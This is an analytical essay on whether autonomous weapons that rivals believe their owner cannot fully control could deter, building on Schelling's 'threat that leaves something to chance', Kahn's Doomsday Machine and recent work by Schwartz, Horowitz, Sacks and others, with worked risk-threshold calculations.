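# Deliberate unpredictability of autonomous weapons as a source of deterrence

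## What it means for a threat to leave something to chance

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. According to one argument, a state could gain if its rivals believed it did not fully control such weapons, because a rival may yield to a danger that nobody can call off. This argument concerns deterrence, which means keeping a rival from doing something by making it fear the consequences. It also applies to coercion, a broader term that covers threats to make a rival act as well as threats to stop it from acting.

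The argument grew out of the study of nuclear crises. Thomas Schelling, an American economist, set out its core in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), long before weapons could learn from data. Most of the evidence still concerns nuclear weapons, so the nuclear case comes before autonomous weapons here.

### The credibility problem

A nuclear-armed state can threaten a rival with enormous harm. But if enough of the rival's own nuclear weapons would survive a first attack, the state would suffer the same harm if it carried out the threat. The rival can work this out, and may reasonably conclude that the threat is a bluff. A threat's credibility is how likely the rival thinks the threatener is to carry it out. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) gives two reasons why nuclear coercion usually fails, which are the fear of retaliation and the stigma on using nuclear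 weapons at all.

The difficulty is worst when a state makes threats on someone else's behalf. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling wrote that nobody seems to doubt that federal troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France.

One remedy is for the threatener to remove its own way out, which strategists call tying hands. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to plan for a fight. The standard illustration is the game of chicken, in which two cars drive at each other and the first driver to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, apply this example to nuclear crises and point out that governments seldom commit themselves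 so completely. A leader can put missiles on hair-trigger alert or hand launch authority to junior officers, but somebody still has to decide to fire. Schelling similarly worried that however firmly the United States made a threat, the Soviet Union would expect it to reconsider and find a way out.

Throwing away the steering wheel has another drawback. If the second driver looks away at the wrong moment, both drivers die, so a sane driver might never take the gamble.

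### Threatening a risk

Schelling's solution was to threaten a risk of disaster instead of disaster itself, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance." He gives the example of two people in a rowing boat. If one tells the other to row or he will tip the boat over and drown them both, the other will not believe him. If he starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, the other will take the order more seriously. But he has to actually rock the boat, because talking about it achieves nothing.

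When a threat leaves something to chance, in Schelling's sense, the threatener does not fully control whether it is carried out. The threatener tells its rival, "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure." If a government instead says it might retaliate depending on how it feels at the time, it admits that it has kept the choice, and its rival will guess that it will choose survival over retaliation.

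A small chance of disaster can be enough to deter. Suppose a rival gains 1 by crossing a line unharmed, gains nothing by holding back, and loses X if disaster follows. If the probability of disaster is p, crossing the line is worth (1 − p) − pX on average, which falls below zero once p exceeds 1/(1 + X). If the loss is 99 times the gain, any probability above 1 per cent is enough. The threatening state runs the same risk, and the rival can more easily believe that it would accept a 1 per cent chance of ruin than certain ruin. The threatening state also loses less if it misjudges its rival. If it threatens a one-in-twenty chance of war and the rival goes ahead anyway, it still has nineteen chances in twenty of avoiding war. This argument assumes that the rival weighs odds. Schelling also set conditions on the risk, including that it stay tolerable while the rival is still deciding.

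In brinkmanship, each side raises a shared risk of disaster until one of them gives way. Schelling pictured the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper towards a chasm, with two climbers roped together on it. He disliked the popular image of a cliff edge, where a person can stand on firm ground and decide whether to jump. On the slope, either climber can frighten the other by moving down to where the footing is bad, because he may then slip despite his best efforts and drag the other after him. Announcing that he will jump would not have this effect. The slope is irregular, so neither the climbers nor anyone watching can tell exactly how much danger another step adds.

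In the Cold War, the sources of chance were mostly human. Schelling pointed to accidents, false alarms, the actions of third parties, and hurried government decisions that depend a good deal on who happens to be in the room. He thought troops on their way to Berlin might worry Moscow less because of the ground they could hold than because they might start a bigger war that nobody intended. Getting away with a provocation once would prove little about its safety, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe. Strategists still use the idea. Seibt (2026) applies it to Taiwan but warns that the strategy is precarious and depends on the calculations and assumptions of Chinese leaders.

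### Machines, dice, madmen and secrets

Several other ways of frightening a rival look much like this one, and the differences matter once the weapon is a machine.

An automatic threat is one that a machine carries out when a stated trigger occurs. It deters because the response is certain. A computer has nothing to lose in a nuclear war, so the rival cannot hope that it will reconsider. Making such a threat is like throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken, because it gives up the ability to back down. A machine that sometimes failed to respond, or responded when nothing had happened, would be a worse deterrent. *The Art of Commitment* reports that in 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically." The Soviet Union later deployed a partly automatic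 retaliation system, Perimeter.

Schelling illustrated a random risk with an imaginary black box, containing a roulette wheel, that he would set down in front of the Soviets. The wheel spins once a day, and he has told them the probability that a spin will start a total war. The box keeps running until they meet his demands, and he cannot stop it. Like an autonomous weapon, the box is a machine. It follows its design exactly, but nobody knows on which day it will go off, or whether it ever will.

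When a leader seems mad, the doubt is about what a person will choose. Schelling took his example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which the London police leave a maker of explosives alone because they believe he would blow himself up along with them. He has perfect control of the detonator, so their only doubt is whether he would choose to use it. Schelling granted that a reputation for madness can be useful but thought it a poor tool for a government that has to look responsible in the rest of its foreign policy.

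Keeping a weapon's capabilities secret is different from leaving something to chance. A state that hides the range of its drones, or the rules they follow, keeps its rival guessing but still knows the answer and controls the weapons. Schelling's remarks on "keeping the enemy guessing" are closest to this case. He thought it might make sense as long as the enemy was not left guessing about the threatener's own motives. A rival who has to guess whether a state will choose war may well guess that it won't.

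An AI weapon that its owner cannot control is closest to the random risk, because what happens depends partly on something outside anyone's decision and the owner shares the danger. It is more like the irregular slope than the roulette box, because nobody can announce the odds. The threat is not strictly automatic, even though a machine does the firing, because an automatic threat needs the machine to do exactly what its owner said it would.

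The disaster Schelling had in mind was general nuclear war. A drone attack on the wrong convoy is a far smaller event, and it would alarm a government mainly because it could lead to something larger, as Schelling thought limited wars could. Anyone who applies his argument to conventional weapons therefore has to show how the conflict could escalate as well as how control could be lost.

### Why the owner may not know what the weapon will do

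Testing a weapon may still leave its owner unsure how it will behave. The International Committee of the Red Cross distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which concerns how it will perform in a particular circumstance. A weapon might pick the right target in 99 trials out of 100, yet its owner might have no way to tell in advance which trial would fail. An owner may also understand how a system works without knowing what outcome it will produce.

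Part of the trouble is that engineers train the software on a large number of examples instead of writing rules for recognising a tank. What the model has learned is stored in a mass of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. This opacity is tolerable in some uses. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) considers a recognition system that only identifies objects for a human operator, who can catch a mistake before it causes harm. In a weapon that engages targets by itself, the same mistake can lead to an attack.

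Autonomous weapons can also fail in situations unlike their training. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes how accuracy declines as a war changes the battlefield and the training data no longer matches it, for instance when soldiers change their uniforms. It also describes weapons that learn a subtly wrong goal, giving the hypothetical example of a surveillance drone that starts tracking aid convoys as suspicious. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, concluded that autonomous systems will inevitably have failures that are impossible to anticipate.

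An enemy can bring such situations about on purpose. A 2015 article in Defense One pointed out that testers can harden a system only against risks they know of, while an opponent in the field is trying to hack, spoof or jam it. Greater autonomy also makes hijacking easier. An intruder has to replicate the controls of a remotely piloted aircraft, but only has to alter the high-level orders of an autonomous one, which then carries them out.

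The hardest outcome to predict is an encounter between two sides' autonomous weapons, because neither side can rehearse with the other's machines. The usual evidence comes from finance. Schwartz and Horowitz recount that in the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading systems helped wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars of market value in minutes. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, asked in an interview with 80,000 Hours whether there could be a "flash war", in which machines escalate too fast for people to intervene. The digital-rights group EFF (2018) called the interactions between deployed military systems impossible to model. In a report quoted by Gizmodo, Scharre also worried that weapons of the same type may share a flaw and all fail at once. The risk would then be much larger than one would estimate from a single drone's failure rate. But stock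 exchanges differ greatly from battlefields, and the case for a flash war rests more on the analogy than on anything observed in combat.

The owner of an AI weapon, unlike someone rolling dice, can narrow the uncertainty by testing the weapon, limiting where and for how long it operates, monitoring it, and keeping a way to recall it. How well each method works depends on the cause of the uncertainty. Limits on area and time, for example, reduce the harm an opaque system can do but do not make it any less opaque.

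### Out of control, or thought to be

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stresses that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A government might be unable to say what a group of drones will attack after launch but still decide whether to launch them, over which stretch of sea, and with how much fuel. Its rival has less to fear from those drones than from a force that no one can stop from launching. So "the weapons are out of control" is too vague to serve as a threat until it is clear what the owner can no longer do.

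Deterrence depends on whether the rival thinks the weapons are out of control, even if they aren't. A state with perfectly dependable weapons could therefore claim to have lost control of them. Schwartz and Horowitz see this temptation with automated nuclear launch, where a successful bluff would bring the advantage without the danger. Conversely, erratic weapons that the rival thinks are dependable add to the risk of disaster without deterring anyone. This may be the more likely error, since governments, as Schelling observed, have strong reasons not to advertise their capacity for catastrophic mistakes.

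Two questions remain: whether a rival who believes a state has partly lost control of its weapons will back down, and whether a state relying on such a threat would refuse control methods offered to it. It might, if it thought the danger had to be real to be convincing. But a state that needs only the appearance of danger could secretly accept every control method available.

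## The case that weapons seen as out of control deter

A government that dismisses a threat as a bluff expects the leader who made it to consider the consequences and back down. If a machine makes the decision instead, there is no one to back down, and the other government may prefer not to find out what the machine will do. The strongest form of the argument for weapons outside their owner's control adds that a small chance of disaster is enough to deter, so the machine does not have to be dependable. The parts of this argument come from different authors, most of whom write about nuclear weapons and several of whom advise against acting on it.

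### The person who still has to choose

In ordinary brinkmanship, events may get out of control, but someone must still decide to use the weapon. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) illustrates this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. An American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, air defences shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and there were several false warnings of missile attack. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev controlled these incidents, but each could choose how to respond. Pauly and McDermott write that only a doomsday machine built beforehand would take away that choice.

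The remaining choice makes the threat hard to believe. Pauly and McDermott discuss an objection by the political scientist Robert Powell, who argued that Schelling's threat still relies on somebody acting irrationally at the end. If nobody plausibly would, the threat leaves nothing to chance.

Giving the decision to more junior people helps only a little. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances, and an officer may be readier to fire than a head of state. But officers hesitate too. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) recounts how a Soviet early-warning system showed an incoming American nuclear attack in 1983. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack, which gives a rival some reason to count on human caution.

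Pauly and McDermott answer Powell by pointing to human emotion rather than machines. Leaders who are angry, frightened or humiliated may do things they would never do when calm, and their rivals cannot be sure what they are feeling. On this view, a threat can work even when a person keeps full control of the weapons. Replacing a furious president with a machine that fires only on a stated trigger might even remove some of the danger the rival feared. Delegation to a machine would then add credibility only if rivals trust human caution more than they fear human anger, which may be true of some leaders and not others.

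### Handing the decision to a machine

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) discuss the doomsday machine that Pauly and McDermott set aside. They argue that automated launch makes a nuclear threat more believable because it removes more human choice than hair-trigger alerts, public promises or delegation to officers do. In the published version, they quote the political scientist Dan Reiter's view that a computer "is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal."

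A rival also cannot bargain with an autonomous weapon. During a crisis, a threatened rival can usually write to the other side's leader, offer a concession, ask for more time or threaten to retaliate. None of this affects a program that is waiting for a radar signal, so the rival can influence the outcome only by staying on its own side of the line.

Schwartz and Horowitz distinguish a threat's credibility, which is how likely the rival thinks the weapons are to be used, from its effectiveness, which is how willing the rival is to back down. They expect automation to make threats more credible and therefore more effective. They also suggest that a leader might find it easier to explain a retreat to voters by pointing to the machine. Their survey experiments on British politicians and members of the public partly supported this theory.

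Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that people still have to design the system and switch it on, and that they may keep a way to override it. But under the theory, leaders make their choice earlier, when disaster is only a possibility they hope to avoid. Leaders who would never order a nuclear strike might therefore still switch on a machine that could. The rival then has to judge whether they really did so, which is difficult to prove, and leaders are known to dislike giving up personal control.

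An override seems to bring back a human who might back down, but people do not always use the overrides they have. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes how an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people aboard. The operators had one minute to stop it but trusted the system. One accident under such time pressure is weak evidence about what a president would do, but it gives a rival some reason not to count on the override being used. The same paper warns that a commitment nobody can easily revoke may bring a short-term advantage and then leave no way to de-escalate.

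### How small a risk would be enough

The rival does not need to be sure that the machine will fire, or even that it exists. In general form, a rival that gains G by defying the threat safely, and loses L in a disaster of probability p, should yield when

pL > (1 − p)G, which is the same as p > G/(G + L).

With G = 10 and L = 1,000, the threshold is 10/1,010, or just under 1 per cent.

With these numbers, even a small suspicion that a machine controls the weapons can change the rival's decision. Suppose the rival sees only a 0.5 per cent chance that a human leader would carry out the threat, so it defies the threat. If it also sees a 1 per cent chance that the leader has handed the decision to a machine that would certainly fire, the total risk rises to about 1.5 per cent, and the rival should yield. If the machine would fire only half the time, the rival would have to think delegation twice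 as likely to reach roughly the same figure. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue similarly, without the arithmetic, that a reasonable, non-zero probability of delegation might be enough to make a state consider backing down.

This calculation leaves out the harm a rival suffers by giving in, such as lost territory or humiliation. If that harm is C, the threshold becomes (G + C)/(G + L). With C = 90 it is almost 10 per cent, ten times higher than before. This is one reason why it is harder to force a rival to undo something than to stop it from starting, because undoing it means retreating in public and giving up something the rival already holds.

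The calculation may also overstate how well small risks deter. If a 1 per cent risk were generally enough, nuclear-armed states would get their way far more often than they do. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear weapons help states to coerce others beyond defending themselves. In the 1999 Kargil War, Pakistan moved troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and hoped that its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the change, but India fought back. We cannot tell from the formula whether Indian leaders put the risk close to zero, in which case a machine might have changed their minds, or cared so much about the territory that no small risk would have moved them, even with a machine involved.

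### Why an undependable machine might serve

The argument so far supports an automatic threat, made by a machine that does exactly what its owner announced, and a malfunction would only weaken that threat. The case for weapons that might or might not act needs a further argument. The best one builds on Schelling's point that a state loses less if it misjudges its rival when it has threatened only a risk of harm.

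Suppose this state also stands to gain 10 and lose 1,000, and believes that its rival will yield 19 times out of 20. If its machine is certain to fire when the rival defies it, the expected gain is 9.5 and the expected loss is 50. This is a bad bet unless the rival is more than 99 per cent likely to yield. If the machine has only a 2 per cent chance of firing when defied, the expected loss falls to 1, and the risk is still twice what is needed to make the rival back down. A state that cannot be almost certain its rival will yield should therefore prefer the uncertain machine, provided the rival finds it frightening enough.

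Schwartz and Horowitz expected people to think an accidental launch more likely under automation, and suggested that this might also encourage a rival to give way. An accident could happen even if the rival gives way, but doing so may end the crisis and leave less time for one. If an activated system carries a 0.1 per cent risk of accidental launch each day, for example, the risk is about 3 per cent over a month-long standoff and only 0.2 per cent over two days. The rival therefore has a reason to settle quickly, as long as it expects the owner to switch the system off afterwards, which the owner can do only if it has kept some control.

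People may also fear unknown odds more than known ones. Politicians might back down from a machine without thinking it more likely to fire, and Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the reason may be that the politicians were less sure of their own estimates. They compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a person guards against an infinite loss even if it is unlikely. The threshold calculation leaves out such caution because it uses only the average estimate. If the effect is real, it would favour learning systems over simple programmed triggers, because nobody can give reliable odds on what an opaque system will do. It might also fade as governments became used to the technology.

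### Who would be tempted

Schwartz and Horowitz expect most leaders to refuse to automate nuclear use, but they identify several situations in which a government might consider it. It may fear that a stronger nuclear power could kill its leaders in a first strike. It may fear that AI has sped up conventional war so much that it could lose before its leaders had time to react. Or it may already be weaker on the battlefield, or losing, and turn to nuclear threats because it has few other options. Leaders who expect to lose power if they are defeated may take risks to avoid defeat that a secure government would not. Schwartz and Horowitz add that rivals may be more likely to believe that an autocrat has delegated nuclear use to machines if he is known to distrust his own armed forces.

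A government that distrusts its officers may still be reluctant to delegate decisions to machines. Sacks (2023) points out in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* that the Chinese Communist Party doubts its officers' decision-making, which makes delegation attractive, but also values central control, which makes it unattractive.

Horowitz's central argument is that the more confident a state is that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike, the less likely it is to add AI to them in dangerous ways. He grants that the evidence is thin because militaries have hardly begun adding it. The one well-known precedent fits his view. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand and the standard example of a doomsday machine, so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leadership. By most accounts the system, once switched on, looked for signs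 of a nuclear attack and then tried to contact the leadership. If nobody answered, it passed launch authority to a more junior officer in a protected bunker, who made the final decision. Scholars disagree about the details and about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

The best-known American proposal also comes from fear of a first strike. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argue that new weapons are taking away the president's time to respond. Soviet bombers would have needed hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes, submarine-launched missiles cut it to about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might cut it to six. Lowther and McGiffin describe three conventional remedies: forces better able to survive a first strike, better warning combined with a policy of striking first, and weapons placed close enough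 to rivals to put them under the same time pressure. Their fourth option is an AI system that would detect an attack, choose a response the president had approved in advance, and order it. This would go further than Perimeter because the system itself would assess the attack and choose the response.

Lowther and McGiffin want an enemy to be certain that retaliation will follow, so unpredictability has no value in their scheme. They favour a narrow system over one that learns freely, list AI's many failures as a drawback, and say that fears of designers losing control should be taken seriously. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the United States should continue to rule out a "dead hand". Both sides were arguing about whether a machine should guarantee retaliation, and neither proposed using its errors to frighten anyone.

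A state that fears a first strike wants an autonomous weapon that works every time. An unreliable one is of much use only to a state trying to win a dispute it would otherwise lose, and such a state also has the most reason to exaggerate how little control it has over its weapons.

### Drones, patrols and blockades

Conventional forces have long served as tripwires. A small force on an ally's soil cannot stop an invasion, but an attacker would have to kill its troops, and their government would then find it very hard to stay out of the war. Sacks cites the army brigade that the United States sent to West Berlin in 1961 as an example.

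Machines are poor replacements for these troops. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) quotes Schelling's remark that such soldiers can die heroically, and adds that robots cannot. Leys contrasts the American outcry when Iran detained ten US sailors in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized a US Navy underwater drone that December. If robots replaced the American troops in South Korea, he argues, South Koreans might doubt that the United States would defend them.

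An autonomous force could still act as a tripwire by opening fire automatically. Leys imagines weapons placed in Korea in advance and programmed to attack the North if a large enough force crossed the border. To convince everyone that Washington would not call them off, the weapons would cut their communications with American commanders when an attack was triggered. The plan applies the logic of the doomsday machine to conventional weapons and carries the same danger. Leys warns that a software fault or a large military exercise could set off a war nobody wanted.

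Uncrewed patrols are a milder case. In another of Leys's scenarios, an American drone escorting a fighter over the South China Sea rams a Chinese drone that has come too close. Each side blames the other and sends more machines. Leys concludes that such patrols may make crises more likely but less dangerous, because no pilots die. That makes the patrols harder to use as a threat, because although more encounters create more chances for something to go wrong, each one is less frightening.

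Drones can exert the kind of pressure that nuclear weapons do only if they are quite likely to attack, or if an attack is quite likely to escalate. Suppose a rival would gain 10 by defiance, and the worst outcome is the loss of some ships it values at 30. The risk of that loss must exceed 25 per cent to deter the rival. If it instead fears a major war, with a loss of 1,000, a total risk of 1 per cent is enough. But if only one attack in twenty would lead to such a war, the weapons would need about a 20 per cent chance of attacking, leaving aside the direct damage.

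Sacks gives the fullest treatment of unpredictable conventional weapons. He imagines a naval blockade of autonomous vessels set to engage any foreign craft that comes within a certain distance. An aggressor approaches with crewed ships, and the defender tries to signal that no human controls the blockade. The result depends on whether the weapons really behave predictably and on what the aggressor believes.

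| Sacks's name for the case | Do the weapons behave predictably? | What does the aggressor believe? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tripwire deterrence | Yes | That they will attack at the line |
| Tripwire bluff | No | That they will attack at the line |
| Single-side uncertainty | Yes | It is unsure what they will do |
| Brinkmanship deterrence | No | It is unsure, and so is the defender |

Brinkmanship deterrence is closest to Schelling's threat. Under single-side uncertainty, the defender could have the same effect on the aggressor while knowing that its own weapons were dependable. Sacks, however, thinks tripwire deterrence is the most stable of the four types, because both sides know where the line is and what happens when the aggressor crosses it.

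He does allow that unpredictability may itself deter. An adversary that cannot tell how an autonomous weapon will act might hold back for fear that the weapon's abilities exceed its own. But such an adversary mainly fears losing the fight, and secrecy about a perfectly controlled weapon could produce the same fear. The rival in Schelling's argument fears a disaster that neither side wants.

Militaries have ordinary reasons to build weapons that they might be unable to stop. In a war between major powers, each side would attack the other's satellites and communications, so weapons that can keep operating without contact are valuable. Leys adds that making such a weapon perfectly predictable would leave it vulnerable to a more adaptable opponent. A state could therefore acquire the means to make this kind of threat without planning to.

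Straub (2016), in *Consideration of the use of autonomous, non-recallable unmanned vehicles and programs*, comes closest to the full argument that a state gains when rivals think it can neither predict nor stop its own weapons. He examines unmanned vehicles and software that their owners cannot recall as a possible deterrent, including in limited wars. He compares them with mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, and with the Japanese soldiers who kept fighting after the Second World War ended. But a weapon that nobody can recall may still be predictable, as a sea mine is. Straub's deterrent depends on the owner's inability to stop the weapon, while Sacks's remark is about an adversary's inability to predict what it will do. Schwartz and Horowitz explain why removing human choice might make a threat believable. The full argument combines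 all three ideas, and none of these authors makes it as a whole.

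## The case that risk deters only while its owner controls it

A rival gains less safety by backing down if the weapons might still attack afterwards, and it gains none if they are just as likely to attack either way. The simple threshold for when a small risk deters leaves this out. The reply from within deterrence theory is that a risk is useful only if it depends on what the rival does, the owner can adjust its size, and it ends when the rival complies. A state that has really lost control of its weapons cannot meet any of these conditions.

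### Schelling's conditions

In the opening chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling wrote that a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if it carries an implicit promise of "nondestruction in the event he complies." He worried that if a state could disarm its rival in a surprise attack, the rival might strike first because complying would not protect it. Weapons that might attack a rival even when it complies create the same problem.

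Chapter 7 of the book covers threats that the threatener carries out by mistake. A householder's gun may go off before the burglar has a chance to surrender, and a guard dog may bite people who never entered the property. Some threats always carry this risk. Schelling imagined a hitchhiker who pulls a gun on a driver. The driver speeds up and says he will kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker has no reason to believe him until the car is going dangerously fast, and then needs a few moments to react, during which the car may crash. The driver therefore has to pick a speed whose danger he can bear for those moments. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty and certain to leave the road at sixty, he would have no credible threat, because the hitchhiker would know he would never reach sixty.

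Schelling turned this into a formula. Suppose that a weapon fires with probability p if the rival defies the threat and with probability ap by mistake, where a measures how indiscriminate the weapon is. If the threatener gains 1 when the threat works and loses Y when the weapon fires by mistake, the threat is worth making only if

(1 − ap) − apY > 0, which is the same as p < 1/(a(1 + Y)).

The risk therefore has an upper limit as well as a lower one. If each side stands to gain 1 and lose 99, a risk of just over 1 per cent is needed to deter the rival. If the dog is half as likely to bite passers-by as trespassers (a = 0.5), the upper limit is 2 per cent, so some levels of risk satisfy both limits. If the dog bites everyone alike (a = 1), the upper limit falls to 1 per cent and no level of risk satisfies both.

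In the next chapter, on the threat that leaves something to chance, Schelling made the danger depend on the rival's conduct. He thought the chance of accidental war might restrain Moscow because that chance rose when Moscow put pressure on other countries and fell when the pressure eased. He also wanted the danger to increase by degrees, so he described a series of tripwires, each with its own chance mechanism, rather than a single one that either sets off a general war or does nothing. The daily risk grows as an attacker moves from one wire to the next.

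The danger also has to end when the rival complies. This matters most when a state wants its rival to undo something, because the punishment then begins before the rival has made its choice. Schelling's example is a European country with a small nuclear force that wants the Soviet army out of Hungary. Every day it sends a missile over the Soviet Union, carrying a nuclear weapon that a random device will explode somewhere unless the defences shoot it down first. The sooner the army leaves, the sooner both countries are out of danger. If the missiles were going to keep coming anyway, they would give the army no reason to leave.

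The roulette box does not break this rule, even though its owner cannot switch it off, because it runs only until the Soviets meet the demands. The owner can no longer stop it if he loses his nerve, but the Soviets can still stop it by complying. Weapons that are simply out of control do not work like this, because nobody can stop them, including the rival.

Schelling wrote that one should generally keep the likelihood of accidental war to a minimum. In an article from the same year, *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), he called for strategic forces that would not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm.

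### Kahn and the Doomsday Machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable (Wohlstetter, 2010, *Herman Kahn*). A machine that nobody can stop might do very well on the first four and still fail the last two.

Kahn's example was the Doomsday Machine, which he described in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). Air Force Magazine reprinted the passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). For perhaps $10 billion, a government buries a device that can kill everyone on Earth and connects it to a computer and hundreds of sensors. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the United States, the device goes off. Apart from the chance of coding errors, Kahn thought it close to an ideal deterrent against a direct attack. He rejected it because any deterrent may fail, and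 a failure of this one "kills too many people and kills them too automatically." Putting people in charge of the device would not have satisfied him either, because he doubted that any Western country would spend billions to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the world.

The part of this objection that concerns the size of the disaster has less force against a group of armed drones than against a machine that ends human life. Kahn's warnings about accidents apply to drones more easily. He argued that a deterrent must not look too dangerous to its owner, its allies, neutral countries or even the enemy. An enemy that lives in constant fear of an accident may conclude "better a fearful end than an endless fear," and attack. Wohlstetter also notes Kahn's finding that most people, when made to choose, preferred a nuclear force that was safe from accidents but open to a clever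 attack over an invulnerable one with a 1 per cent risk of accidental war. A government that wanted to frighten a rival with an accident-prone force would have to persuade its own public to accept that force too.

### When giving way is dangerous too

Schelling subtracted the risk of a mistake from the threatener's gain but kept the rival's threshold fixed. That threshold should also change, because a rival that might suffer the disaster even after obeying has less reason to obey. The calculation below extends his argument and is not in his book.

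Call p the risk if defied and q the risk if obeyed. A rival that gains G by safe defiance and loses L in a disaster can expect (1 − p)G − pL if it defies the threat and −qL if it gives way. It should therefore yield when

(p − q)L > (1 − p)G, which is the same as p > (G + qL)/(G + L).

The table uses the same invented stakes as before, a gain of 10 and a loss of 1,000, for both sides. The last column shows the value of a successful threat to the threatening state, 10(1 − q) − 1,000q.

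| Risk if obeyed (q) | Risk if defied (p) needed to make the rival yield | Value of a successful threat to its owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.99% | 10 |
| 0.5% | 1.49% | 4.95 |
| 1% | 1.98% | −0.1 |
| 2% | 2.97% | −10.2 |

The rival cares only about the extra danger of defiance. To deter it, the risk if defied (p) has to stay about one percentage point above the risk if obeyed (q), so raising q from zero to 1 per cent doubles the p that the state needs. If q equals p, the left-hand side of the first inequality is zero and no risk deters, however large. The threatening state stops benefiting before q reaches that level, because a 1 per cent risk if obeyed wipes out the whole value of a successful threat, even before counting the cases in which the threat fails.

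Losing control of a weapon is likely to raise the risk of disaster both when the rival defies the threat and when it gives way, so the threat's effect depends on how much danger the rival avoids by giving way. If giving way halves the danger, the risk from defiance must be about 2 per cent to move the rival. If giving way removes only a tenth of the danger, that risk must be 9 per cent, and if it removes only a hundredth, 50 per cent. With these stakes, a threat is worth making only if giving way removes about half of the danger or more. Otherwise, at any risk large enough to move the rival, the threatening state's expected loss exceeds its gain of 10. A state that cared more about the dispute than its rival did could accept a weapon whose danger fell less when the rival gave way.

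The problem grows over time because a rival has to keep obeying a deterrent threat, perhaps for decades, and the risk it faces even when it obeys accumulates. An accident risk of 0.1 per cent a year comes to about 1 per cent over ten years, which is enough to cancel a gain of 10. A state could avoid most of this risk by storing the weapons until a crisis began and recalling them afterwards, but only if it controlled them well enough to do so.

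### When both sides have such weapons

Kahn expected any advantage from an automatic threat to be brief. He imagined a second device, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, which would enforce a published code of acts forbidden to the Soviets. Kahn wrote that the Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own code, and that the first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side to build a Doomsday Machine. Once both machines existed, neither side could therefore make itself safe by obeying the other's code.

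Autonomous weapons would be easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, point out that autonomous weapons need no ores or centrifuges and can use parts from civilian industry, such as the optical sensors in self-driving cars. They expect an arms race and greater crisis instability, meaning that each side in a crisis has more reason to attack, and to do so before it has time to weigh the evidence.

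Suppose two rivals successfully threaten each other over separate disputes, but each side's weapons carry a 0.5 per cent risk of disaster even when the other side obeys. If the accidents are independent, the combined risk is 1 − (0.995 × 0.995), or just under 1 per cent. The value of each state's success falls from about 5 to slightly below zero. Yet neither would gain by disarming alone, because it would lose its own gain of 10 and still bear the risk from the other side's weapons. Each therefore has a reason to keep its weapons, even though both states would be better off if neither had them.

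Even this sum may be too optimistic, because the two sides' weapons could trigger each other. Schelling described an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. If one side's drone fired by mistake and the other side's drones fired back, each state's risk would depend partly on how its rival had programmed its drones.

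### What the formal models assume about control

In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) models brinkmanship as a contest that becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts. Each state decides how much risk it will accept before it quits. Its resolve is the most risk it would accept if it were sure the other state would then quit. Powell's formula for resolve, (G + C)/(G + L), is the same as the earlier threshold for a rival that loses something by giving in.

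Powell compares the contest to an auction in which every bidder pays. The state willing to run more risk wins, but both sides run the risk at which the loser drops out. If both know who is more resolute, the less resolute state never bids, so crises occur only when the states are unsure which of them that is. Even then, they bid cautiously. In one of Powell's examples, a state with a resolve of 10 per cent runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent, because a higher bid would add more danger than it was worth.

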